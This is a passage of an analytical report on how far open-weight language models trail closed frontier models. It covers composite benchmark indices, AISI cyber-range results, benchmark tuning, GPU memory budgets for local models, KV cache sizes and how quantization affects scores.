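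To limit the effect of uninformative scores, Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's scores are between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests and 264 models and explains how the index also corrects for lucky guesses and faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers.

Ho and colleagues say that one number can't describe a model's ability, although every index of this kind assumes it can. Their fit underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on coding tasks. On a test that uses images, it overestimated several Claude models and underestimated Gemini models. A lag measured on a composite index is therefore an average over abilities whose own lags may be quite different.

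### When the index changes its tests

Artificial Analysis publishes two composite indices. The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on current tests. Version 5.0.1 uses nine tests and weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability at 25% each. The Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis uses for its charts over time, is an item response estimate.

The Intelligence Index is good for comparing models on the same day, but its scale changes when its tests change. As datamager points out, its top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 a year later, although the frontier had moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6.

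Mixing test versions can produce a lag that looks reasonable but is wrong. GPT-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.0, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and GLM-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.1. Treating the two scores as equal would give GLM-5.2 a lag of 6.1 months. On version 4.1 alone, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, and the lag was 3.4 months.

Rescoring every old model on the new tests would solve this, but it takes time and money. Raschka (2026) keeps a gallery of model designs with their index scores. By 2 November, 87 of its models had a page at Artificial Analysis, but only 15 had a total score on version 5.0 of the index. A look-back needs scores for the older frontier models, so it may not be possible to measure the lag with a new version until testers have rescored them.

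Linked scales avoid the problem in two ways. In datamager's index, a model's published score never changes, and any new test must be scaled to fit the existing scores. In the ECI, new results can change every score, which is why the May and September editions give different lags. Fixed scores are easier to cite but can preserve an early mistake.

### The lag that was heading for zero

Dborin's forecast that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026 used the Intelligence Index, while the flat average of just under five months covered 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. The lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two on the coding index, but had grown moderately on most of the other measures.

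How can an index show such a different trend from the tests behind it? The arithmetic of averages gives a likely answer. Suppose the frontier's score on each test rises at a steady rate *b*, open-weight models are *L* months behind on that test, and the test has weight *w* in the index. The lag on the index is then

lag = Σ*wbL* / Σ*wb*

Each test affects the lag on the index in proportion to its official weight multiplied by how fast its scores are rising. For example, suppose two tests have equal weight. Coding scores rise by 30 points a year with a lag of 2 months, and knowledge scores rise by 5 points a year with a lag of 8 months. The average of the two lags is 5 months, but the lag on the index is 2.9 months. A saturated test, where *b* is close to zero, has almost no influence. Coding accounted for much of the total improvement in Dborin's data, so the index mostly measured how quickly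 open-weight models were catching up at coding.

Both numbers are valid. The lag on the index better suits a reader who mainly wants a coding model, and the average lag over tests better suits one who wants a model for many kinds of tasks.

Changing the index also changed the result at the time. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* used ECI scores to redo a Twitter chart of the lag on the Intelligence Index, and the sharp fall in the lag at the end of the original chart did not appear in the same way.

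On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, or about 3.1 months. This is closer to Dborin's flat average than to zero, although it comes from the Progress Index.

### Tasks with many steps

In GPQA Diamond, a model answers separate questions, while in an agentic test it works toward a goal that takes many steps to reach. PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified are agentic, and 60% of the current Intelligence Index comes from tests in which models change code, work in a terminal, or produce files and actions for an office task.

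The best evidence on how the length of a task affects the lag comes from AISI's cyber tests. Its short tasks each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The comparison used 70 of them, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

The long tasks, called cyber ranges, are simulated networks that a model must break into from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got as far, on average over ten runs, as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

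Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. If one model completes each step 99% of the time and another 97%, the first completes all 32 steps 72% of the time and the second 38%. But a larger score gap doesn't by itself mean a longer lag, because older closed models also had to get through every step. The lag grows only if open-weight models are worse at sustained work than closed models that match them on short tasks, as AISI's two results suggest they are.

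From these results, Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 465* that open-weight models can look strong but lack some of closed models' ability to generalise. AISI is more cautious because it has far fewer cyber ranges than short tasks, and a model that stalls on a range may lack either the particular hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

Kimi K3 got further a month later. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it averaged 17 steps, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the whole attack in one run out of ten. Its overall cyber score is less certain than other models' because it comes from a single test with 41 tasks.

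Other estimates of the cyber lag are similar. AISI had measured 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at 4 to 8 months, using outside data on general capability. In October 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its Cyber ECI. The lag may have grown after June, which would fit with the large jumps that closed models made in April, but this is uncertain because AISI and Epoch AI use different tests.

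A model's score also depends on the agent program and the token budget. CAISI ran every model in the same simple agent program. On PortBench, it gave each model a budget of one million weighted tokens. Output tokens count in full, while input tokens count at 25% when the model first reads them and at 2% each time it rereads them. CAISI thinks such choices explain why its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers'.

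To check whether its token limit affected the results, AISI raised it from 2.5 million to 50 million on the short tasks and used its full set of 96 tasks. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same closed models. AISI did not try to tune its setup to the open-weight models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

### Tuning to the test

Developers know which public tests buyers look at and can prepare for them. One easy way, which Cloutier and colleagues describe, is to build practice tasks that closely resemble the benchmark and train the model on them. The model's score then rises by more than its usefulness. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own set of tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic's software around it is better.

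A developer can also shorten the apparent lag without any special training, by choosing which results to publish. DeepSeek's report covered tests on which V4 Pro was close to the American frontier. CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw any results, and V4 Pro did worse on several that DeepSeek had left out.

In Ihle's count of 17 benchmarks, lags were longer on private tests, and tuning to public questions is one likely reason. It can't be the only reason for GLM-5.2's uneven results, because GLM-5.2 is also far behind on ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, which are public. Both tests are agentic and far from saturated, and either property could matter as much as secrecy.

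The problem is probably worse for models that run on a gaming PC. Epoch AI estimated that they lag by 6 to 12 months, but warned that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. It didn't say how much longer. The four measures behind the estimate used public questions or votes on chat answers, and none was a long agentic task.

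Small models are particularly weak at recalling facts because they have fewer parameters to store them in. Consistent with this, Qwen3.5-27B beat GPT-5 on agentic tasks in the April comparison but did much worse on a test of factual reliability. For a local model, a knowledge test may therefore give a longer lag than an agentic one, the reverse of what AISI found for large open-weight models.

### Whether each test belongs to an era

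Cloutier and colleagues object to using any single scale from 2023 to the present. They argue that people design a benchmark to separate the models of its time, developers improve on it until it saturates, and people then stop caring about it. They divide the period into three eras and use different tests for each. These are school mathematics and trivia questions for the early scaling era, contest mathematics and expert questions for the reasoning era, and work in a terminal and on the web for the agentic era.

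Each era has its own scale, which sets the best result on each test to 100 and averages the tests. Llama 2 70B, the first open-weight model to approach the frontier, was 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo on the first scale. DeepSeek R1 was 12.1 points behind o1 on the second. These gaps are in different units, so the drop from 35.8 to 12.1 doesn't show that open-weight models were catching up. Only the catch-up times in months can be compared across eras, and they depend on which model one chooses as the start of each era.

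A linked scale corrects for the changing units. When a harder test arrives and every model scores 15%, the fit attributes the low scores to the test's difficulty and leaves the models' estimated abilities unchanged. On datamager's scale, which does this and so doesn't require assigning GPT-5 to an era, open-weight models reached GPT-5's level in January 2026, about five months after GPT-5 came out.

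But linking can't establish that tests from different eras measure the same thing. If long agentic work is partly a separate skill, a model that is good at answering questions but poor at long tasks gets a score in between, and its measured lag depends on how many tests of each kind went into the fit. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 sees one clear break in the frontier's trend, when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and a more debatable one with the agentic models that followed Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues are right that old tests provide little information about the newest skills, even if their scores fit well on a common scale.

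Linked scales can give very different lags for the same model, such as Kimi K3. In August 2026, it was 54 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on datamager's scale, which is one to two months of progress at the rates datamager uses. On the Progress Index, it was 95 days behind when its weights came out. On the ECI, the frontier had reached its level 4.7 months before the weights came out, according to Epoch AI's September scores. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz considered more than benchmarks and guessed six months. He noted that the published scores all came from running the model at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than its closed rivals used.

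## Which models fit in 24 or 32 GB of graphics memory

The size limits used so far for local models, 28 billion parameters on an RTX 4090 and 40 billion on an RTX 5090, come from a memory budget in Somala and Emberson's analysis:

VRAM needed = weights + KV cache + overhead

The KV cache is the working memory a model keeps for the text it has read and written, and overhead is the memory the software itself uses. Epoch AI assumes 0.54 bytes per parameter for the weights, which is typical of 4-bit copies. It adds 6.6 GiB for a cache of about 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB for overhead. A GiB, or gibibyte, is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than a decimal gigabyte.

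The weights of a 27-billion-parameter model then take 13.6 GiB, and the total memory needed is 22.2 GiB. The model just fits on an RTX 4090, whose 24 GB Epoch AI counts as 22.4 GiB. Epoch AI counts the RTX 5090's 32 GB as 29.8 GiB. By the same calculation, the largest model that fits on it has 42 billion parameters, but Epoch AI uses 40 billion.

### The card has more memory than Epoch AI assumed

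Epoch AI reads the 24 GB on NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 4090* page as decimal gigabytes (a billion bytes each), but the cards report more memory to software than this reading implies. An error log in the forum thread *How to understand OOM and foresee memory usage* lists an RTX 5090's total capacity as 31.36 GiB. A program was already using 29.98 GiB of that, more than the 29.8 GiB that Epoch AI's reading would give the whole 32 GB card.

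The same kind of message shows 23.65 GiB for an RTX 4090. So the advertised figures are in gibibytes, and a program can use about 98% of that memory. If the figures were in decimal gigabytes, the RTX 4090 would have 1.3 GiB less usable memory and the RTX 5090 almost 1.6 GiB less. The difference is enough for another 3 billion parameters on either card.

### The cache is much smaller than it used to be

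The bigger correction is to the KV cache. As a model reads each token, every attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses later to look back at that token. Keeping them saves computing them again for every new token. Each layer has several heads that do this in parallel, so the size of the cache is

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

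The factor of 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. NVIDIA's developer guide gives the same formula but counts all the attention heads, not just the KV heads. That was right for older models, in which every head had its own keys and values.

Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, describe a model of this older kind with 32.5 billion parameters, 60 layers and 52 heads of size 128. At 8 bits (one byte) per number, 8,192 tokens need

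2 × 60 × 52 × 128 × 8,192 × 1 = 6.5 billion bytes, or 6.1 GiB.

This is close to Epoch AI's 6.6 GiB. Epoch AI also says the cache would grow to 15 GiB at 20,000 tokens, and the formula gives 14.9 GiB for this model. The budget therefore seems to assume a cache like that of the first LLaMA models.

Most of the local models in Epoch AI's own table don't work this way. *GQA* (2023) introduced grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-32B has 64 layers and 64 query heads but only 8 KV heads, and *CompKV* (2026) gives the head size as 128. The same 8,192 tokens need

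2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 8,192 × 1 = 1.07 billion bytes, or exactly 1 GiB.

Using all 64 heads in the formula by mistake would give 8 GiB.

With the reported card memory and a 1 GiB cache, the maximum model size rises from 27 to 41 billion parameters on the RTX 4090 and from 42 to 56 billion on the RTX 5090. By this calculation, the RTX 4090 can run every model that Epoch AI allowed only on the RTX 5090.

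### Longer texts lower the ceiling again

Many of the models that fit in memory with a context budget of 8,000 tokens need a larger one. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, and an agent that reads files and runs commands may need far more. Alibaba's Qwen team advises leaving room for at least 128,000 tokens with Qwen3.6-27B, because the model relies on long contexts for complex tasks.

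The cache grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The table below shows its size in GiB at 8 bits per number. The long-context figures for LLaMA are hypothetical, since that model couldn't handle such long texts.

| Model | 8,192 tokens | 32,768 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 33B (2023) | 6.1 | 24.4 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 1.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 0.25 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

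Qwen3.8-27B needs only a quarter as much memory for its growing KV cache as Qwen3-32B, because most of its layers don't keep one. According to Qwen, 48 of its 64 layers use linear attention, which compresses the earlier text into a state of fixed size. The other 16 layers have 4 KV heads of size 256. Raschka's *kv cache calculations* counts only the growing cache for such hybrid models, so the fixed-size state takes additional memory.

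Gemma 4 31B saves memory differently. 50 of its 60 layers use only recent tokens, so the software can delete those layers' older cache entries. By Raschka's count, each token adds 850 KiB to the cache at 16 bits, but only 50 KiB of this is in the ten layers that need the whole text. At 131,072 tokens, the full cache takes 106 GiB. If the software deletes what it can, the ten layers take a little over 6 GiB and the other 50 take a fixed amount.

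The next table gives the size, in billions of parameters, of the largest model that fits under each set of assumptions. All rows use 0.54 bytes per parameter and 2 GiB of overhead.

| Assumptions | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's card memory and cache | 27 | 42 |
| Reported card memory, Epoch AI's cache | 30 | 45 |
| Reported card memory, 1 GiB cache (Qwen3-32B at 8,192 tokens) | 41 | 56 |
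| Reported card memory, 4 GiB cache (Qwen3-32B at 32,768 tokens) | 35 | 50 |
| Reported card memory, 16 GiB cache (Qwen3-32B at 131,072 tokens) | 11 | 27 |

The bottom row is a little too strict for the RTX 4090, because smaller models usually have fewer layers and a smaller cache. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers and its cache needs 10 GiB for 131,072 tokens, so it would still fit. Qwen3-32B would need about 34 GiB at that length, so it would not fit on either card.

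Storing the cache at 16 bits instead of 8 doubles its size. At 32,768 tokens, this lowers the size limits to 27 billion parameters for 24 GB and 42 billion for 32 GB, the same as under Epoch AI's assumptions. Epoch AI allows 6.6 GiB for a cache of 8,000 tokens, which is more than a modern model needs. At 8 bits, that much memory would hold about 54,000 tokens for Qwen3-32B, so Epoch AI's limits are still reasonable for agent work of moderate length.

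Hybrid models need little extra memory even for long contexts. With a 4 GiB cache at 131,072 tokens, the largest models that fit in 24 and 32 GB have 35 and 50 billion parameters, respectively. Two models of equal size can need very different amounts of memory for the same text, so a parameter limit alone can't determine which models fit.

### Real copies can be larger than the formula predicts

The estimate of 0.54 bytes per parameter is also uncertain. In the RTX 5090 log, a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.6-27B took up 18.47 GiB, or 0.73 bytes per parameter. The copy included a small extra component for predicting several tokens at once, but that is probably not the main reason for the difference.

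Some 4-bit copies leave part of the model at 16 bits. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B AWQ* describes a copy that leaves the two tables that translate between tokens and the model's internal numbers at 16 bits. Each table has 248,320 entries of 5,120 numbers, so together they hold 2.5 billion parameters. They take 4.7 GiB at 16 bits and would take 1.3 GiB at 0.54 bytes per parameter.

At 0.73 bytes per parameter and with a 1 GiB cache, the largest model that fits has 30 billion parameters on the RTX 4090 and 41 billion on the RTX 5090. But this ratio would be too high for Qwen3-32B, whose vocabulary is about 60% as large. With 16-bit tables, Qwen3-32B would take about 18.6 GiB. On an RTX 4090, this leaves 3 GiB for the cache after overhead, enough for about 25,000 tokens.

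The overhead can also be far more than 2 GiB. In the same log, vLLM, a program people mostly use to serve many requests at once, was using 11.5 GiB beyond the weights when it failed to allocate another 1.56 GiB of cache. The user had requested a context of only 16,384 tokens. Some of the 11.5 GiB was probably cache it had already reserved, and some came from optional features that speed up generation.

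A model that runs out of memory in one program may fit in a simpler one. In *OOM Trying to run Gemma 4 31B NVFP4 on 2x16GB*, a user reports that a 4-bit copy of Gemma 4 31B ran out of memory on two 16 GB cards in vLLM, even with a context of 1,024 tokens. The user also reports that a 4-bit copy runs on the same cards in llama.cpp, a program popular with home users, with plenty of memory to spare.

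Running several agents at once takes even more memory. FriendliAI's page gives measurements for Qwen3.8-27B on two 24 GB cards. The cache has room for 697,368 tokens with one request at a time but only 32,516 with eight, because the software keeps a separate copy of the linear-attention state for each request. A claim that a model "fits" should therefore state the quantized copy, context length, program and number of simultaneous requests.

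### How many months the size limit is worth

Many open-weight models have 32 or 33 billion parameters, just above Epoch AI's limit for the RTX 4090. They fit within the corrected budget, at least for contexts up to about 25,000 tokens. The GPQA Diamond scores show how much including them changes the lag.

The table below gives lags in months. It uses the same frontier dates as the earlier threshold crossings and applies one size limit to the whole period.

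| Threshold | First model up to 28 billion | Lag | First model up to 33 billion | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | Phi-4 (57.5), 12 Dec 2024 | 13.2 | Qwen2.5 32B (47.0), 17 Sept 2024 | 10.4 |
| 45% | Phi-4 | 9.4 | Qwen2.5 32B | 6.6 |
| 50% | Phi-4 | 5.7 | QwQ-32B-Preview (56.0), 28 Nov 2024 | 5.3 |
| 55% | Phi-4 | 3.0 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 2.5 |
| 60% | EXAONE Deep 7.8B (62.6), 19 March 2025 | 6.2 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (62.0), 22 Jan 2025 | 4.3 |
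| 65% | Phi-4 Reasoning Plus (68.9), 30 April 2025 | 4.8 | EXAONE Deep 32B (66.1), 19 March 2025 | 3.4 |
| 70% | none by 5 Aug 2025 | more than 8.0 | EXAONE 4.0 32B (74.0), 15 July 2025 | 7.3 |

If the limit is fixed at 33 billion parameters, the seven lags average 5.7 months, a month less than under Epoch AI's changing limit. If it is fixed at 28 billion, the average is at least 7.2 months and, because Qwen3.5-27B had passed 70% by February 2026, at most 8.1. Lowering the limit by five billion parameters therefore adds between 1.5 and 2.5 months to the average lag on this test.

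The effect on a single day can be much larger. The day before Phi-4 came out, the look-back lag was at least 13.2 months. It would have been 3.0 months if a 24 GB card were counted as able to hold QwQ-32B-Preview, a 33-billion-parameter model released two weeks earlier.

Some of these crossings depend on small margins. Phi-4 Reasoning Plus missed 70% by about three questions out of 198. If it had answered those correctly, the lag at that threshold under the 28-billion-parameter limit would have been 4.8 months instead of more than 8. It would also have reached 70% before EXAONE 4.0, a larger model with 32 billion parameters.

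Any limit from 33 to 40 billion parameters gives the same lags in these data, because every record-setting model above 28 billion has 32 or 33 billion. The corrected limit of 56 billion for the RTX 5090 might allow stronger models, but Epoch AI didn't collect scores for models above 40 billion.

Which column applies can depend on context length. Someone who wanted 131,072 tokens of context on an RTX 5090 in 2025 could run a model of at most about 27 billion parameters, assuming a cache like Qwen3-32B's, so the 28-billion column fits that case better. GPQA Diamond questions don't need that much context, so a lag measured on them is weak evidence of the lag on long agent tasks.

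For now, the choice between a 24 GB and a 32 GB card hardly affects the lag. Nanbeige4.3-33B leads Qwen3.8-27B by only three points on the Progress Index, and both should fit on either card with a short context when quantized to 4 bits.

### One card throughout, or the newest card

Epoch AI's limit rises with the RTX 5090, so its lag applies to people who own the newest top gaming card. Someone who bought an RTX 4090 in 2023 and kept it doesn't benefit from that increase. Some of the catching up that Epoch AI measures therefore requires users to buy a new card.

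Under Epoch AI's limits on model size, the new card shortened the GPQA Diamond lag by 1.2 months at 60%, 1.4 months at 65% and at least 0.7 months at 70%. But if the RTX 4090 could already run 33-billion-parameter models, none of this improvement needed new hardware, and the apparent gain came from setting the older card's limit too low.

Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, argues for judging progress on a fixed machine. His example is an RTX 3090, a 24 GB card from 2020, on which he once ran Llama 2 and now runs Qwen3.6-27B. He says that GLM-4.5 Air, which he dates to July 2025, needed at least four such cards, and that one card can now run a much more capable model. Qwen3.6-27B was available by late April 2026, so the memory needed fell to a quarter in about nine months. Osman bases the capability comparison on his own judgement and cites no benchmark for it.

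Osman supports his case with the "densing law" from a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The study examined 51 open base models (models before training as assistants) on five tests. The number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halved about every 3.5 months. If the same rate applies here, it can convert extra memory into time:

months gained = 3.5 × log₂(new ceiling / old ceiling)

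Moving from 41 to 56 billion parameters would gain 1.6 months, and Epoch AI's step from 28 to 40 billion would gain 1.8. Both are close to the gain of 1.2 to 1.4 months in the GPQA Diamond data. So a one-off upgrade from 24 to 32 GB gains about as much as waiting six or seven weeks for better models.

The same rule helps explain why Osman calls his forecast for GLM-5.2 conservative. Shrinking that model from 744 billion parameters to 56 billion takes 3.7 halvings, or 13 months by the rule, and he allows 18. But the rule comes from older tests of base models and may not hold for agents that work on long tasks.

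The hardware limit could also be a price. From March to May 2026, GPUDojo's *NVIDIA RTX 5090* page showed prices between $3,844 and $3,880, more than 50% above the August 2025 price. A buyer with $2,500 could have bought the card in 2025 but not in spring 2026. The lag at a fixed price can therefore grow even while local models improve.

A fixed card seems best for measuring progress in the models, because nothing else changes. The newest card is suited to measuring what enthusiasts can run today. In either case, the limit on model size should rest on the same assumptions about memory use for every card, or a change in those assumptions will look like a change in the lag.

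### Two cards

Two RTX 4090s have 48 GB between them and two RTX 5090s have 64 GB, but they don't act as one large card. Runpod's *nvidia rtx 4090* guide explains that neither card supports NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection between cards. The software has to split the AI model and pass data between the cards, and each card has its own overhead.

Llama 3.1 70B shows what this allows. Its weights take about 35 GiB at 0.54 bytes per parameter, too much for either single card. Denneman (2026), in *The Dynamic World of LLM Runtime Memory*, calculates a cache of 42.95 GB for 131,072 tokens at 16 bits, which is 40 GiB, or 20 GiB at 8 bits. With 2 GiB of overhead per card, the totals are:

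| Context and cache precision | Memory needed | Two RTX 4090s (47.3 GiB) | Two RTX 5090s (62.7 GiB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32,768 tokens, 8 bits | 44 GiB | fits | fits |
| 131,072 tokens, 8 bits | 59 GiB | does not fit | fits |
| 131,072 tokens, 16 bits | 79 GiB | does not fit | does not fit |

Under the densing law, doubling the memory with a second card should cut the lag by about 3.5 months, but only if someone has released a good model in the new size range. Otherwise the second card is more useful for longer contexts, a higher-precision copy of the same model or running several agents at once. At spring 2026 prices, a pair of RTX 5090s cost about $7,700, so it is hard to call a machine with two of them an ordinary gaming PC.

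Osman makes the bolder claim that by March 2026 a single RTX PRO 6000, a 96 GB workstation card, could run a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5, about four months after Opus 4.5's release. He names no test, and AISI's results make this hard to accept as a general claim. GLM-5.2, which is far too large for that card, didn't reach Opus 4.5's level on AISI's long cyber tasks until June.

### Macs and other machines with shared memory

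Epoch AI's definition covers only Nvidia gaming cards. It leaves out computers whose processor and graphics chip share memory, such as Apple's Macs and Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop with 128 GB. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, a 200-billion-parameter model takes 108 GB, so it could fit on a DGX Spark with some room for the cache and the operating system.

Under the densing law, going from 56 to 200 billion parameters would shorten the lag by about six months. This is probably an overestimate, because most models of that size are mixture-of-experts models, and Epoch AI notes that these perform worse than ordinary models with the same total parameters.

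Shared memory is also slower. An ordinary 27-billion-parameter model has about 14.6 GB of weights to read for each token at 4 bits, so the speed of the memory sets an upper limit on the speed of the model:

| Machine | Memory speed | Most tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 5090 | 1,792 GB/s | 123 |
| Mac with M2 Ultra | 800 GB/s | 55 |
| DGX Spark | 273 GB/s | 19 |

All three speeds are fast enough for a conversation. Willison (2026) quotes Georgi Gerganov, the creator of llama.cpp, who had used Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for coding on an M2 Ultra and an RTX 5090. But a 20,000-token answer would take at least 17 minutes on a DGX Spark and less than 3 minutes on an RTX 5090. A definition of "local" that includes these machines should therefore state a minimum speed as well as an amount of memory.

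## What quantization does to the score being compared

The size limits for local models assume 4-bit copies, but the scores in a lag study often come from 8-bit or 16-bit copies of the same models. If quantizing a model lowers its score, the study understates the lag for someone running the model at home.

### Blocks, scales and rounding

A 16-bit parameter can take about 65,000 values, but a 4-bit one can take only 16. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes how llama.cpp's simplest 4-bit format approximates the original parameters. The format divides them into blocks of 32 and stores one scale for each block. Each parameter becomes a whole number from −8 to 7, and multiplying that number by the scale gives back an approximate value.

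Suppose the largest value in a block is 0.35. With a scale of 0.05, the whole number 7 represents it exactly. A parameter of 0.12 is 2.4 times the scale, which the software rounds to 2 and later reads back as 0.10. If the block also contained a value of 1.4, the scale would have to be 0.2, and 0.12 would come back as 0.2. A single large value makes the other values in its block less accurate, so small blocks help. Removing a bit roughly doubles the scale and quadruples the average squared error.

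The scales take up memory too. A 16-bit scale shared by 32 parameters adds half a bit to each, so a "4-bit" parameter takes up 4.5 bits. A variant that also stores a 16-bit offset for each block takes up 5. Larger blocks reduce this overhead, but most formats keep some parts of the model at higher precision. Epoch AI's figure of 0.54 bytes per parameter is equivalent to 4.3 bits. 3-bit formats also exceed their nominal size. Kurt lists one at about 3.5 bits, but it shrank Llama 3.1 8B by only 75%, which works out to 4.0 bits per parameter.

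Better methods use sample text to decide how to round. GPTQ, for example, is designed to keep each layer's output close to the original, and AWQ protects the parameters that affect the output most.

The table below applies this to a model with 32 billion parameters, assuming 1 GiB for the KV cache and 2 GiB of overhead per card.

| Version | Bits per parameter | Weights in GiB | Smallest setup that holds it |
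| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 16 | 59.6 | more than two RTX 5090s |
| 8-bit | 8.5 | 31.7 | two RTX 4090s |
| 4-bit | 4.5 | 16.8 | one RTX 4090 |
| 3-bit | 3.6 | 13.4 | one RTX 4090, with room for longer texts |

The 8-bit weights alone are slightly too large for a single RTX 5090.

### The version that fits and the version with the score

Epoch AI included 32-billion-parameter models in its August 2025 analysis because their 4-bit versions fit on a gaming GPU. It then looked for a published score for each model, first from Artificial Analysis, then in its own benchmark database, and finally from the developer. Its table does not list the precision used for each score.

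The precision at which a model was tested is hard to determine afterwards. Artificial Analysis lists quantization as a known limitation in its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* and promises to move towards full disclosure of the methods used. Willison notes that most developers leave quantization to other people, so they presumably tested the versions they trained.

Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, from a newer project, gives the best clue to how testers normally run models. To check whether hosting firms serve a model faithfully, the company compares each hosted version with a reference copy that it runs itself on eight data-centre GPUs, at the highest recommended precision. None of the listed reference models is in Epoch AI's table. But if testers treated the 32-billion-parameter models of 2025 the same way, they ran them at 16 bits,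 while home users run them at about 4.

The mismatch disappears when the developer releases the model in low precision. OpenAI's gpt-oss models come with most of their weights at 4 bits, and Artificial Analysis uses that version of gpt-oss-120b as its reference. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 62% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's table, and a home user can download essentially the same model that produced that score.

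Several of the largest open-weight models are also native 4-bit or 8-bit models. Kimi K2 Thinking takes up 594 GB, compared with 1.03 TB for the earlier Kimi K2, a difference Willison attributes to its 4-bit format. Their scores therefore need little or no correction for quantization, but the scores of many small models do. Comparing the two groups without that correction understates the extra lag from running a model at home, as the earlier estimate of at least 84 days probably does.

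### How many points the smaller copies lose

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested two models from Epoch AI's table, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. The table below gives each model's average score, in percent, over three mathematics tests, GPQA Diamond and a programming test. Each range covers two or three quantization methods. The 8-bit versions also used 8 bits for the KV cache and intermediate results.

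| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 billion parameters | 71.9 | 70.6 to 72.9 | 69.9 to 70.3 | 66.6 to 69.1 |
| 32 billion parameters | 74.5 | 72.9 to 75.1 | 72.7 to 73.7 | 69.7 to 71.3 |

At 8 bits there is no clear loss. At 4 bits the larger model loses 1 to 2 points, and at 3 bits it loses 3 to 5.

Results on a single test are much noisier. On GPQA Diamond, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 65.2% at 16 bits, and its three 8-bit versions scored 60.6%, 65.2% and 70.7%. Rounding to 8 bits is unlikely to make a model 5 points better or worse, so most of that spread is probably chance. The two 4-bit versions scored 63.6% and 67.2%, which is consistent with little or no loss. Epoch AI lists 62% for the same model, so changing the tester moved the score more than 4-bit quantization did.

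Quantization causes small losses on knowledge questions. Kurt tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its score fell from 63.5% to between 59.3% and 62.3% in three 3-bit formats. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-30B on the harder MMLU-Pro. It scored 80% at 16 bits, 75 to 81% at 4 bits and 72 to 78% at 3 bits. They used only 100 questions, so a difference of a few points means little.

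Quantization lowers scores more on tasks that require long reasoning. On problems from the AIME mathematics contest, Liu and colleagues found that 3-bit AWQ lowered the score of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model by 10 points and that of QwQ-32B by 15. At 4 bits, AWQ did not lower the DeepSeek model's score, but GPTQ lowered it by 8 points. Small models may already lose accuracy at 4 bits. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a 4-bit copy of the reasoning model L1 did so much worse on mathematics, science and law-school admission questions that the rest of the study used only 8-bit copies.

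Quantized models may also produce longer reasoning. Lian and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B wrote 4 to 14% more reasoning at 4 bits with three of the four methods, and 43% more with plain rounding. At 3 bits the increase was 19 to 60%. Liu and colleagues saw no such increase at 4 bits, so the effect probably depends on the model and the method. Where it occurs, someone who limits how long a model may reason will lose more points than these tests suggest.

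**Long-context** tests gave the most worrying 4-bit results, though for models from 2024. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 9,700 examples, most with long inputs. Scores fell by less than 1 point on average with the 8-bit methods, and by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points with three 4-bit methods. Losses grew with input length. A loss measured on one model is a poor guide to the loss on another, since with the worst method Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on a test of finding facts in long texts in many languages, while Qwen2.5 72B gained 0.6 points with the same method and test.

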